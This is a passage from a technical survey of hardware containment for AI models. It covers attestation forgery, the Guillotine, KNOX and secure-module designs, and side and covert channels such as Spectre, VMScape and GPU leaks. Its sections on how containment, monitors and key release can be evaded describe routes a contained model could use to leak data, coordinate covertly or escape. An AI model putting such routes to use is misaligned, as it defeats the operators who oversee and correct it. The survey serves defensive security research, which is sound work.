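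Companies have since begun to use the GPU version. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Apple plans to use NVIDIA GPUs to expand its Private Cloud Compute service, and Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on Blackwell GPUs in customers' own data centres. *The Serialized Bridge* describes confidential inference on Hopper as close to normal speed when computation dominates, and slower when the system moves a lot of data between the CPU and the GPU.

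Policy researchers are more interested in the evidence that confidential computing can provide than in its secrecy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much computation a training run used, or let an outside auditor evaluate a model without seeing its weights. It also considers mechanisms that would verify a chip's location or make it stop working without a valid licence. These would help governments check what a developer is doing on hardware the developer owns, so the paper lists resistance to tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem.

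### Physical attacks on the hardware

That problem became more pressing in October 2025, when researchers disclosed a physical attack on the newest server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack requires control of the host's operating system and a device between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000.

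The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines fully up to date and officially trusted. With such a key, an attacker can sign false evidence for a machine that has no TEE. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the work unprotected, by presenting another computer's report as their own. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

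The vendors do not plan to fix this on existing hardware. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps such physical attacks out of scope, as the company did with two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which used similar devices on older Intel servers. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks. By its makers' own account, then, current server hardware does not meet RAND's condition on physical protection.

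TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit the fact that these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires changes to the encryption circuit inside the CPU, so a software update would not be enough. It adds that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because someone has to install the device on the machine. Several services that relied on TEEs have since begun to check that a machine is in a secure location, or to accept only specific processors known to be in one.

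A model that can act only through software cannot attach a device to a memory module, so the main danger to containment is forged attestation evidence. If someone extracts one machine's attestation key, a key service that accepts signatures from that key could release the weights to a computer with none of the approved limits.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that breaks attestation on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. The attack extracts a root secret from which the chips derive the keys that sign their attestation reports. It does not require anyone to be near the machine, so guards and location checks do not help. An operator who relies on key release to contain a model has to decide which processor generations the key service will release keys to.

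## What containment designs have been proposed?

Confidential computing alone does not contain a model. Researchers began proposing containment designs before today's large language models existed. Most of these designs are still proposals, but one company has already built a model's weights into a chip.

### Containers for testing an unknown AI

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) ask how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Developers learn what a system does by running it, so they have to run it before they know whether that is safe. They describe a container that keeps the system from tampering with its surroundings and lets the testers trust what they observe.

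Such a container has to close unintended channels in and out, protect logs and debugging information, and support runtime checks that the AI cannot remove. It also has to make tests repeatable, return the hardware to a clean state after each test, and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. Unwritable memory helps most with the logs, the checks and the clean reset. The reset works only if the AI never has access to a device that would let it rewrite firmware. The wireless sensor described earlier did not meet this condition.

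Babcock and colleagues found no existing mechanism good enough alone, so they proposed several layers, with detectors that would trigger if an AI broke through one of them. Two weaknesses they knew of still matter. Rowhammer can corrupt memory even when the program causing it is written in a memory-safe language, and GPUs had complex firmware and shared memory with the host but lacked a CPU's protections. Guo and colleagues' later finding was slightly more hopeful, since the GPUs they tested had a working read-only bit, although the driver left it unset.

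The 2016 paper also classed containment as light, medium or heavy according to how much it hinders developers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) gave examples of each. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment, which hinders developers modestly, includes specialised hardware. Heavy containment is meant to hold against a superintelligent AI, but few developers would accept how much it hinders them. It might limit the AI to a handful of yes-or-no answers, or run it entirely under an encryption scheme that allows calculation on encrypted data.

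Developers compete, so anyone who adopted heavy containment would probably fall behind. Light containment would hold them back less, but it is unreliable. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough either, because it would not protect the monitors or the test results from the AI.

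On this scale, a driver that sets the read-only bit on the weights would count as light containment, because it needs no new chip and should add almost no run-time overhead. The 2017 paper presents all containment, light or heavy, as a temporary measure for testing systems until developers have given them more robust safety properties.

### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed a much stricter design, which they call provably compliant hardware. A GPU would come with a formal specification of what programs may do on it, and every program would have to carry a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. The GPU would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid.

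The idea depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be enormous, but checking a finished proof is quick. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof, as long as it did not write the checker. One checker for mathematical proofs has only about 300 lines of code, and a checker of that size would easily meet Anderson's requirement that a protection mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

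Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than a proof is safe against a very capable AI. A real computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it always stays within some limit, it can break that limit in some way. A capable enough AI may find out how.

The argument is sound for a formal model of a computer, but a physical chip can depart from its model. Rowhammer, for example, changes memory cells that no instruction wrote to, so a proof about instructions would not cover it unless the model of the memory chip included it. Tegmark and Omohundro list a framework for provably compliant hardware as an open challenge. Such a framework would have to bound the errors that come from treating a physical device as a formal system.

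The proposal also fits poorly with the AI that companies run, because the leading models of 2026 are still neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify, so they expect other AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof.

A GPU could apply the idea more narrowly by requiring only a proof that a GPU program never writes to certain addresses. This is close to the original purpose of proof-carrying code, which was to guarantee basic properties such as type safety (a program never treats one kind of data as another). If only the weights need protection, though, a read-only bit would achieve the same with far less work.

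### Guillotine: separate processors for the model and its guard

Guillotine, a hypervisor that Mickens and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed design for containing a model in hardware. It is meant to contain a finished, deployed AI that may be malicious and may study its confinement for a way out. It is also meant to stop a model from improving itself without limit.

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor and the systems it supervises take turns on the same processor cores. Privilege levels stop a supervised system from reading the hypervisor's memory, but both leave traces in shared caches and other circuits, which can leak information. Guillotine therefore has two kinds of core, each with its own caches and main memory. Model cores run only the model's software once the machine has started, and hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor.

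No wires lead from a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so no instruction on a model core can address that memory, much as in a strict Harvard machine. A mistake in a page table cannot give a model core access to it. The hypervisor cores are connected to the model cores, so they can pause a model core, read or change its memory and registers, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power.

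#### The lock on executable pages

The software on a model core can include a whole operating system, with its own kernel and page tables. Guillotine does not supervise how that system manages its memory, so a rule set only in those page tables would not stop a malicious model that had taken over the kernel.

Mickens and colleagues propose enforcing the separation between code and data in the model core's memory management unit (MMU), which only a hypervisor core can configure. The MMU stores the start and end of each region of valid code. It rejects any page-table entry that would make other memory executable and blocks writes to the existing code, so the model can't add or alter machine code to improve itself. The MMU would also block reads of the code, making it harder for the model to study its own software.

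Unlike ordinary W^X, this lock would hold even against the model core's own kernel. The circuit needs little hardware because it only compares addresses with stored limits. Mickens and colleagues liken it to Apple's kernel lock. The hypervisor cores lock their own code in the same way after loading it.

The paper is much less definite about the weights. It says that runaway self-improvement requires access to both code and weights, and when comparing Guillotine with earlier work, it mentions stopping model cores from reading or modifying pages that contain weights. However, the detailed design describes the lock only for executable pages. A ban on reading the weights would also stop a model core from using them for inference. A workable rule would allow reads and forbid writes, and the MMU could enforce it by storing the limits of one more region.

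#### Access to devices

Model cores have no direct connection to disks, network cards or GPUs. Suppose that the model's software needs a document from a database.

1. The model core writes its request into a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor cores.
2. It sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core stop and look.
3. The hypervisor core reads the request and, if it finds it acceptable, operates the network card itself.
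4. The hypervisor core puts the document in the shared area and signals the model core.

The hypervisor grants the model a separate permission, called a port, for each device. Cloud servers often let a virtual machine operate part of a network card directly to save time. Guillotine forbids this because direct access would prevent the hypervisor from inspecting and logging every exchange. A limit on the rate of interrupts keeps a model core from paralysing the hypervisor with constant requests.

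This arrangement meets Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked, because the model core has no other route to a device. It also shortens the hypervisor's code, because the hypervisor doesn't have to divide processors and memory among competing customers. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor small enough to verify formally.

Before loading a model, an administrator's terminal uses attestation to check that the machine has genuine Guillotine hardware and software. On a network, the hypervisor identifies itself as controlling a potentially dangerous model, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors to stop models from working together to improve themselves. The design also includes a misbehaviour detector and a series of increasingly drastic physical shutdowns.

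### Guillotine and the GPU

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a workshop for early ideas in operating systems. They built no prototype and reported no measurements, so it is unknown how much overhead the separate cores would add or how secure a finished system would be.

Guillotine's main gap concerns the GPU. The paper notes that GPUs usually do most of the inference and that the KV cache is in GPU memory. The working copy of the weights is normally there too. Yet Guillotine puts its memory lock in the MMU of a CPU core and treats the GPU as one more device behind a port.

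Writes from a GPU program never pass through that MMU, so the lock would not have protected the weights on the GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested. A new GPU program would not trigger the lock either, because the model core handles the program only as data inside a request, like a Python script.

Guillotine's structure offers a way to close this gap. Since a hypervisor core operates the GPU, it could set the read-only bit on the weights and run only GPU programs from an approved list. But the GPU driver would then be on the hypervisor core, inside the trusted computing base. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues identified GPU drivers as a considerable risk because they are very complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. They suggested limiting the requests that software may send to the GPU, or modifying an open-source driver. Either would suit Guillotine, but would make its simple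 hypervisor much more complex.

Speed is another concern. *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, a reply from the hypervisor vendor Edera, points out that sending all device traffic through hypervisor cores could cause a serious bottleneck, which the original paper does not discuss.

Some assumed numbers show how this could happen. Take a model with 80 layers that runs ten GPU programs per layer for each token and produces 50 tokens a second. The number of requests is

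80 × 10 × 50 = 40,000 per second

If a hypervisor core spends 5 microseconds checking each request to the GPU, checking 40,000 requests takes 0.2 seconds of every second, and the GPU may be idle for much of that time. Inference software can already send a long series of GPU programs as a single request, which would reduce the delay. A fixed series would also be easier to approve in advance. The delay looks manageable for ordinary inference, but only a prototype could show whether it is.

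Edera liked the simplified hypervisor best and was sceptical of the rest. It objected that a modern agent can do harm through the systems it is allowed to control, without leaving its container. This objection applies to every design discussed here. The security expert Schneier (2025) drew attention in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* to the problem Guillotine addresses: many proposed AI safety policies lack a robust technical means of enforcement.

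### Guards that run on existing processors

Guillotine needs processors that do not exist, but two designs from late 2026 use the confidential virtual machines on current servers to separate an agent from its guard.

*Airlock* (2026) addresses the same risk as Guillotine. Agents usually run under a supervisor program that enforces rules on files and networks, handles passwords and keeps the log. If an agent takes over the operating system it shares with the supervisor, the supervisor is no longer reliable. Airlock puts the supervisor in a second confidential virtual machine with a small interface to the agent, so the rules and the log should survive such a takeover. The hardware also isolates both virtual machines from the host. This separation is weaker than Guillotine's because two virtual machines on one server can still share processor circuits. Airlock is also subject to the limits of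 the confidential-computing hardware it runs on.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) instead aims to let regulators observe a model before its release without seeing its weights. It is built on Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100. For each task, a planner model predicts the sequence of tool calls. KNOX turns this into a signed list of permitted tools and system calls (requests to the operating system), along with the regulations that apply. A reference monitor checks each action against the list before it happens and blocks anything that doesn't match. KNOX records the verdicts in a form that several regulators can check independently. The attestation adds less than 1% to the running time.

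KNOX includes a learned safeguard, a language model that judges whether an action complies with the regulations. Its checks on tools and system calls are ordinary comparisons. They protect against outsiders who plant instructions in a web page or document, the threat Duddu and colleagues set out to stop. Duddu and colleagues assume that the models come from trusted sources. A malicious planner could include a harmful tool call in the plan, and the comparison would allow it.

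KNOX's signed evidence also includes a fingerprint of the weights, which helps regulators confirm which model they are observing. The weights in GPU memory would still need a lock.

### A sealed module for the weights

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July, describes a new device called the secure weight module. It would store a model's weights and perform all the inference inside a tamper-resistant case. Other machines could send it inputs and receive outputs, but they would have no command for reading the weights.

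A trusted execution environment still depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose a model's weights. One proposed alternative is a module with no operating system, hypervisor or driver. Its processor would carry out only the operations that inference needs, with no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights.

The module's memory would be split into a write-once store for the weights and a second store for inputs, intermediate values and outputs, presumably including the KV cache. Fixed pathways would connect the two so that weights could enter a calculation but could not leave the module. A separate circuit would raise a fault if it detected an invalid operation.

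The agenda proposes this design to prevent theft of the weights, but the write-once store would also protect their integrity, which containment requires. The division resembles that of a Harvard machine, with weights in place of instructions. The module would not run general GPU programs, so no such program could overwrite the weights. The agent in Irregular's experiments could neither have copied the weights from such a module nor loaded new ones without authority over the module.

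The module would not check whether outputs are harmful, so an agent could do as much damage through its tools as before. The outputs also reveal something about the weights, because an outsider can use them to train a second model that imitates the first. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem and suggest making the outputs less detailed or adding carefully measured noise to them.

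The module would be hard to build. Companies already sell tamper-resistant devices for encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips, and this module needs the equivalent of a full GPU. A GPU has far less than a gigabyte of memory on its processor chip, so the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would require separate memory chips inside the seal, or many modules. The agenda aims for a slowdown of less than 10%. It quotes estimates of 18 months to 4 years for protection against physical tampering by a leading state, and puts the complete module several years away.

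The agenda also leaves open who would hold the keys for loading weights into a module, a choice with political as well as technical consequences. Whoever holds the keys decides which model runs, so containment requires that the agent cannot access them.

More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped rank the agenda's priorities. The module came eighth for importance, four places below confidential computing, and was not among the ten most cost-effective projects. Nobody has tested the module, so these rankings are based on informed opinion. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclosed that some of the recommendations are good for their business, but the module is not one of those.

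### Weights fixed in silicon

The startup Taalas has built its first chip, the HC1, so that no software can change its main weights. The chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights. Other accelerators load the weights into memory, but the HC1's main weights are part of the circuit. They have no page permissions to misconfigure and no update instruction to misuse, and Rowhammer cannot flip their bits because they are not stored in rewritable memory.

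Taalas did this for speed. Ordinary inference spends much of its time moving weights from memory to the processor, which a hardwired chip avoids. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user in its own tests. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) says this is about ten times as fast as a chip from Cerebras, which also makes fast AI hardware, at a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) says the chip is 8.5 times as fast as Cerebras's and 48 times as fast as NVIDIA's GPUs, and draws about 200 watts.

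These figures are for one small model from 2024. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator. The chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, which is very large for a chip. At the same density, a model with 70 billion weights would need about nine such chips. The approach has still attracted serious industry interest. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported in August that AMD was buying Taalas.

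#### What stays writable

Even a hardwired chip needs writable memory for the KV cache, so a prompt can redirect the model as easily as on a GPU. The HC1 also accepts low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without changing the original ones. For one matrix of weights W and an input x, the chip computes

y = Wx + BAx

where A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. The result is the same as if the weights were W + BA. The silicon fixes W, but A and B have to be in memory that software can fill.

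Adapters are small. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, whose matrices are 16 numbers wide, has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, less than 1% as many. But adapters can still have a large effect. According to Gekker and colleagues, research has shown that fine-tuning on relatively few examples can remove a model's safeguards and leave its abilities intact, and adapters are a common way to fine-tune. An operator who relies on the chip for containment would therefore have to lock the adapter memory too, or leave the adapters out.

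#### The price of permanence

If testers discover a dangerous flaw in a model a year after its release, an operator running it on GPUs can load a corrected version the same day. With a hardwired chip, the operator can filter the outputs, try to correct the flaw with an adapter, or switch the chip off. Nexithon Technologies points out that any larger change means manufacturing a new chip. Leading developers release new models every few months.

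Permanent weights preserve any faults the model had when the chip was made. This is a serious drawback for containment because developers often discover a model's faults only after many people have used it. Adapters reduce the problem, but keeping them available for repairs also gives others a way to change the model.

Hardwiring therefore suits a model that has long been in use and does a narrow job, such as a small classifier that monitors a larger system. This monitor would benefit from weights that no intruder could alter, and it would need new weights less often than a general assistant would.

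### How the designs compare

| Design | What is unwritable | Who can change that | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered container (2016 and 2017) | Logs, monitors and firmware, as far as the layers hold | Whoever controls the host software | Separate tools, but no complete container in either paper |
| Provably compliant hardware | Whatever the specification protects | Whoever may change the specification | A proposal that still lacks a formal framework |
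| Guillotine | Executable pages on the model cores, with weight pages only as a stated aim | The hypervisor cores | A position paper |
| KNOX | No lock on the weights, though tampering with the signed record is detectable | Not applicable to the weights | A prototype on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 |
| Secure weight module | All the weights, once loaded | Still undecided, but probably whoever holds the loading keys | A research agenda |
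| Taalas HC1 | The original weights, but not the adapters | Nobody, short of replacing the chip | A working demonstrator |

Only the HC1 is working hardware whose weights software cannot overwrite, but those weights are also hard to correct. If a GPU locked its weights until the next reset, as Apple's chips lock the kernel, software could not overwrite them while the machine was running, and the operator could still load a repaired model by restarting it.

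## What do side channels reveal across a memory boundary?

Page permissions determine whether a read or write succeeds, but not how long it takes or what traces it leaves in circuits that several programs share. A processor can fetch a number from its cache in a few nanoseconds, but needs around a hundred to fetch one from main memory. The cache is small, so one program's data pushes out another's. A program can therefore learn something about another program's activity by timing its own reads, without accessing the other program's memory. Branch predictors, circuits that use past behaviour to guess which instructions come next, keep similar traces. The MMU raises no fault, because both programs make only permitted accesses.

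In a side channel, a victim program unintentionally leaks information to a spy program. A covert channel needs two cooperating programs, one that deliberately creates traces and one that reads them. A contained model's software could be the spy in a side channel or either program in a covert channel.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes such leaks in the case of a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it may still pass on the data it was given. It could write the data to a file for its owner, encode it in the bill, or vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program notices the system speeding up and slowing down. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. The channel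 may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the program has any effect on the system's speed. The customer usually has no sign that the leak happened.

Lampson calls his rule for closing these channels masking. The customer specifies in advance what outsiders will be able to observe, such as the bill and the load on the machine. The operating system then makes the program conform, slowing it down if necessary. Lampson acknowledged that this could require a lot of resources, and that a customer could instead accept some leakage and limit its rate. In 1975, Steven Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance by an unreasonable amount.

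A language model's answers are a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms, and they can usually carry far more information than a covert channel. An agent that can send web requests doesn't need to signal through a cache. Covert channels matter once the operator has restricted the ordinary outputs, or when two copies of a model must not communicate, as Babcock and colleagues required for simultaneous tests.

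### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that undermined most engineers' trust in hardware memory isolation. Both exploit speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by carrying out instructions before it knows whether they should run, then discards the results if it guessed wrong. Discarding the results restores the registers and memory but not the cache, so a discarded instruction can leave a measurable trace.

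The Meltdown attack let user programs read kernel memory on nearly all Intel processors of the time and a few Arm designs. The processor blocked the forbidden read, but only after it had computed with the value. Researchers read kernel memory this way at about 500 kilobytes per second. Operating system developers responded by leaving almost all of the kernel out of the page tables used while a user program runs. Linux developers measured a slowdown of about 5% for typical programs and about 30% in the worst network test. Later processors fixed the flaw in hardware.

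Spectre, which affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors, makes a victim program leak its own memory after the processor guesses wrongly. It is harder to fix because the victim has permission to read the data, so stricter page tables don't help in general. Chip makers and software developers have been fixing one variant after another since it was disclosed.

### Recent leaks on processors

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, is the most relevant recent case for containment because it lets a virtual machine read from the host that supervises it. The exposed memory belongs to QEMU, the host program that provides a virtual machine's devices. SecurityWeek reported that the attack reads 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors. Finding and reading a disk-encryption key took 1,092 seconds, with the software unmodified and in its default configuration. The Linux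 kernel's *VMSCAPE* documentation lists AMD's Zen series, one family of Hygon processors and several Intel generations as affected.

The fix clears the processor's branch predictions after a virtual machine runs and before QEMU runs again. In one set of network tests, Linux developers found that it reduced speed by between 0% and 4.3%. They have also proposed clearing only the predictor's record of recent branches, which reduced speed by at most 2.2% in the same tests. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing mitigations were sufficient and that the company helped Linux developers apply them. Complete protection may need a further setting if two threads share a processor core.

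More leaks followed in 2026, several of them on processors that already had defences against Spectre.

- Two MIT researchers got past Spectre protections on Intel and AMD processors and read the Linux password file in 18 minutes, according to Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*. AMD is correcting the problem, while Intel chose to pay a bounty.
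- SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) covers processors from SiFive and T-Head that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. All the major Spectre variants worked on them, and on one T-Head chip researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Linux has adopted some patches, but defences written for other processors do not transfer directly.
- The research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors through just-in-time compilers, as reported by Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. It can leak the hash (a scrambled form) of a Linux administrator's password within minutes, according to Underhill (2026), in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*.
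- Three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors could expose one process's data to another inside a virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers need to patch the operating system, then stop and restart the machine.

At VMScape's rate, an attacker who has located a 256-bit key can read it in one second, while reading the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would take about 139 years. Slow leaks therefore threaten keys and passwords much more than they threaten a large model's weights. But at Meltdown's faster rate, reading the same weights would take a little over three days.

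A leak at the hosting company Cloudflare shows how hard it is to rely on detection. Its Workers service runs several customers' programs in one process and separates them through the language runtime, without separate page tables. On Cloudflare's production servers, which had AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors, researchers used one program to read a login token they had planted in another of their own, at up to 12 bits per second and with 99.16% accuracy. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) says this was 360 times as fast as an attack from 2021.

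Cloudflare had a system that watched for signs of such attacks and moved suspicious programs into their own process. Its 2021 evaluation found this statistically as secure as giving every customer a separate process, but only against the attacks it tested, so Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies here too. Cloudflare attributed the new leak to a limitation in how it had built the detector, while the researchers blamed the detection method itself. The company has since improved the detector and added hardware memory protection within the process. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in the previous three years.

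### Leaks between users of a GPU

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers recovered about 181 MB for each query to a language model with 7 billion weights, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. They found no such leak on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested. Apple fixed the flaw in its newest chips, Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches, and AMD announced a mode that prevents the leak.

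LeftoverLocals exposed actual data. Newer research on NVIDIA's server GPUs mostly concerns timing and competition for shared circuits, which reveal less. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied the links that join GPUs in one server. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) studied virtual GPUs. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues) and *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested Multi-Instance GPU, the sharing mode with the strongest hardware separation.

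| Research | NVIDIA hardware | Boundary that leaked | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tesla P100 and V100 | Separate but linked GPUs, in one case between two Google Cloud virtual machines | Which of 18 applications was running, with 97.8% accuracy, and which 3D character a program was drawing |
| Jin and colleagues | A10 | Virtual GPUs of different virtual machines | Which web page a user was visiting, with up to 91% accuracy, and where opponents were hiding in a video game |
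| Gu, Levine and colleagues | H100 | Instances with separate parts of the main cache | Which language model was running, and roughly how many tokens it read and wrote |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Instances that share a driver and some counting circuits | Which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94% accuracy, and the number of tokens to within 4.6 on average |

None of these four side channels revealed weights or the words of a prompt. One likely reason is that ordinary inference performs the same series of multiplications whatever the weights are, so its timing depends mainly on the model's size and the text's length.

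Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated token counts under favourable conditions, using a model with only 1 billion weights that handled one prompt at a time, whereas a busy service processes many together. Identifying the model is more robust, since a classifier trained on measurements from one provider's machine still identified the right model 72% of the time on another provider's. Even coarse information such as a token count can be sensitive because it may hint at the topic of a task, as Gu, Levine and colleagues point out.

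Covert channels through the same circuits carry much more. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second between two instances, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. At that rate, a page of text takes about three seconds and 140 GB of weights about four years. Zhang and colleagues report over 70,000 bits per second across links between GPUs, but the weights would still take about six months. An operator who runs two copies of a model on one partitioned GPU therefore can't assume the copies are unable to exchange messages.

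NVIDIA does not regard the GH200 leak as a security issue. It called the leakage coarse and said customers who do not trust each other do not share the links between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the leak does not require customers to share a link. The word "coarse" also fits the side channel better than the covert channel, which carried whatever data the sender chose. NVIDIA also decided that the leak between virtual GPUs was not a bug, though it told Jin and colleagues that newer designs would separate the affected circuits better.

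The H100 result conflicts more directly with NVIDIA's documentation, which describes the divided cache as a protection against cache attacks in confidential computing. NVIDIA acknowledged the report and asked for a three-month delay before publication. Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test partitioning together with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not released the required driver. They also notified AMD, whose MI300X can be partitioned similarly, but had no MI300X to test.

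Dividing one circuit between users often leaves another that they still share. *Veiled Pathways* reported channels between Multi-Instance GPU instances through changes in memory frequency and the circuits that process video. As early as 1973, Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Leaking and altering

A side channel by itself only leaks information, so weights and code can stay intact however much it reveals. Two attacks disclosed in the same week of November 2026 on AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects confidential virtual machines, show the difference between leaking data and altering it.

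The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a team from ETH Zurich and Google used the Skyfall attack to recover the contents of a virtual machine's registers and a disk-encryption key, though the team had modified the test machine to make the key easier to catch. The project's page, *SKYFALL*, adds that the attack exposed decrypted updates to the processor's internal code.

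Mior, an attack from another ETH Zurich team, also alters data, but it defeats access control instead of using a side channel. On an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, a host could read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The host could also make a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one. The attack requires control of both the hypervisor and the machine's start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted.

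AMD lists fixes for both attacks, dated 12 August. According to The Hacker News, AMD planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. If Skyfall exposes a virtual machine that holds a model, the weights may no longer be secret, but they are still the approved ones. After a Mior attack, neither the weights nor the attestation report can be trusted.

Weights can remain unmodified after a leak because the permission bit that protects them does not need to be secret. Someone who learned the entire contents of the page tables still could not write to a read-only page. Whoever learns a password or key, however, can use the authority it carries. For example, an administrator's password lets its holder change the page tables or load new weights. An attacker with the leaked hash would still have to work out the password from it, but a login token may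 work immediately. Some protections against writing, such as memory tagging, also depend on a secret.

Operators can limit this danger by keeping such secrets off the machine that runs the model. Suppose a server accepts a new weights file only if the developer has signed it. The server checks the signature with a public key, which is harmless to leak. The private key, which creates signatures, can stay on a separate machine that no model uses. A side channel on the server then reveals nothing that could be used to sign new weights.

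Sometimes a developer may want secrecy itself, either to prevent theft of the weights or to keep a model from learning how its container works. Mickens and colleagues set the second goal for Guillotine. Slow leaks matter more when secrecy is the goal, since a few kilobytes could describe a monitor's rules.

### Closing the leaks

Side channels and covert channels of this kind need a circuit that both parties use, so the most complete defence is to share no circuits. Guillotine does this by running a model and its hypervisor on separate cores. On existing hardware, an operator can reserve a whole server for one model and put the monitor on another, but loses the savings from sharing. Giving each customer a separate GPU is not always enough. In the test by Zhang and colleagues on Google Cloud, the two virtual machines had their own GPUs, but information still leaked through an unused link between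 the GPUs. The researchers suggest restricting access to the GPU's performance counters and making its clock less precise.

When users take turns on the same circuits, the system can clear what one user leaves behind before the next begins. The fixes for VMScape and LeftoverLocals both do this. Guillotine's hypervisor could also clear every cache and predictor on a model core. This would stop a model from hiding information there for its own later use, a covert channel in which the same program is both sender and receiver. Clearing does not help when two programs use the same circuits at the same time.

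In 2019, Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser combined several of these measures into an approach they called time protection. They argued that an operating system should control what programs can learn from timing as strictly as it controls access to memory. They built the idea into seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness.

1. The kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache and its own copy of most of the kernel.
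2. When the processor switches from one group to another, the kernel clears the circuits that it cannot divide.
3. The kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before the next group starts, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

The third step is a form of Lampson's masking. On Intel and Arm processors, time protection slowed ordinary programs by only a few per cent on average, which is much better than Lipner expected. But some channels stayed open because the processors had no instruction that cleared everything. In a later experiment on an open-source RISC-V processor, the defences were slow and incomplete without hardware support. Adding a single instruction that clears the processor's internal state closed all five covert channels that the researchers tested, with little extra time per switch.

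Processor designers could also remove the traces at their source. ElAtali proposes CacheSquash, a hardware change that makes caches take account of speculation, and reports almost no slowdown. The change hardens a processor against attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown without changes to software, but it would not protect existing processors.

| Defence | Leaks it closes | Leaks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
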